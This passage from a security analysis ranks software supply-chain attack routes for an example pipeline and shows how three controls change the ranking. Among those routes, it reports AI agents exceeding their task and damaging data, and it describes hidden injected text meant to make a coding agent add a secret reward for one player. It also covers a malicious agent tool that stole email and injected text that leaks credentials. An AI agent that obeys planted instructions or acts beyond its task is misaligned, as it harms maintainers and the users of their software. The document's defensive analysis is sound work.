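Stolen credentials and compromised components have the same scores for real cases and the same total, but stolen credentials come first because they also cause many component compromises. Hartman and Johnson, in *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon*, describe how TeamPCP took over a service account at Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. Weeks later, the group used it to move 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action. Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks* traces a hijacked Bitwarden package to npm tokens stolen in an earlier attack on another scanner. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026) lists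 323 packages from a single project, AntV, among the campaign's victims.

GitHub says attacks often start with phishing aimed at maintainers. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code.

The score for agent tools depends on cases involving tools and extensions. One was `postmark-mcp`, a tool server that had 15 clean releases before one that stole email, according to *aiAuthZ* (2026). Malicious instruction files alone would score 0 for real cases, because they have so far succeeded only in experiments such as GitInject. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, models caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs when a tool or package was malicious.

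The evidence does not include a case where injected text got code into a real release. Eykholt and colleagues influenced an assistant's proposed fixes, but a developer still had to accept them. Nakibly and Babo found an attempt in the wild, where hidden text was meant to make a small game's coding agent add a secret reward for one player.

### Changing one rating

The most disputable score is the 3 for real cases of agents exceeding their task, because many of those incidents damaged data rather than software. If we count only incidents that altered software for other people, the score might be 1. Agents exceeding their task would then drop from fourth place to sixth, behind poisoned caches and injected text that leaks a credential. The top three and bottom two places would not change.

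Doubt about the Cline case matters less. If the thief didn't get in through the triage agent, the route in which injected text leaks a credential would score 0 for real cases. It would still rank sixth, because its total of 10 is higher than those of the two routes below it.

### The example pipeline before and after three controls

The date library's team could adopt three of the controls described earlier:

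- **No secrets in agent jobs.** Each agent has only a read-only token, and separate jobs carry out its staged writes.
- **An isolated release job.** The build uses merged code and no cache, and a separate job that runs no repository code publishes the package.
- **Deployment only of approved commits.** A maintainer other than the author approves the commit, and the deployment takes all its files from that commit.

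| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A stolen token with enough access can rewrite a workflow and reach npm and production | The website refuses the release, but a rewritten workflow can still publish to npm |
| Third-party component | Malware in the release job can take the registry's identity token | It can't take the token, but it can alter the package during the build |
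| Agent tool or instruction file | It can take the credentials in the agent's job | It finds little there, but a bad extension can still take over a maintainer's computer |
| Agent exceeding its task | The deployment agent can run any command that the production role allows | It can only propose a deployment or rollback |
| Poisoned cache | Open if the triage agent runs on a schedule; otherwise GitHub's June change blocks it | Closed, because the release restores no cache |
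| Injected text that leaks a credential | The model key and job token are within reach | Only a read-only token for a public repository is left |
| Injected text that ships code | No person has to approve the change | A maintainer also has to miss the problem before it reaches the website, but not before it reaches npm |
| Edit after approval | There is no maintainer's approval to get around | Closed for files in the repository |

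The controls largely eliminate poisoned caches, leaked credentials and edits after approval. Among the remaining threats to this pipeline, injected text that ships code is now a greater concern than agents exceeding their task. The latter ranked fourth because of incidents that mostly involved agents with direct power to do harm, which these agents no longer have. Stolen credentials, compromised components and compromised tools remain the top three because none of the controls stops an attacker from stealing a maintainer's token or infecting a supplier.

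The npm package is the biggest remaining gap because it can reach other projects before the deployment check runs. Staged publishing, with the same approval check before each release, would narrow this gap.
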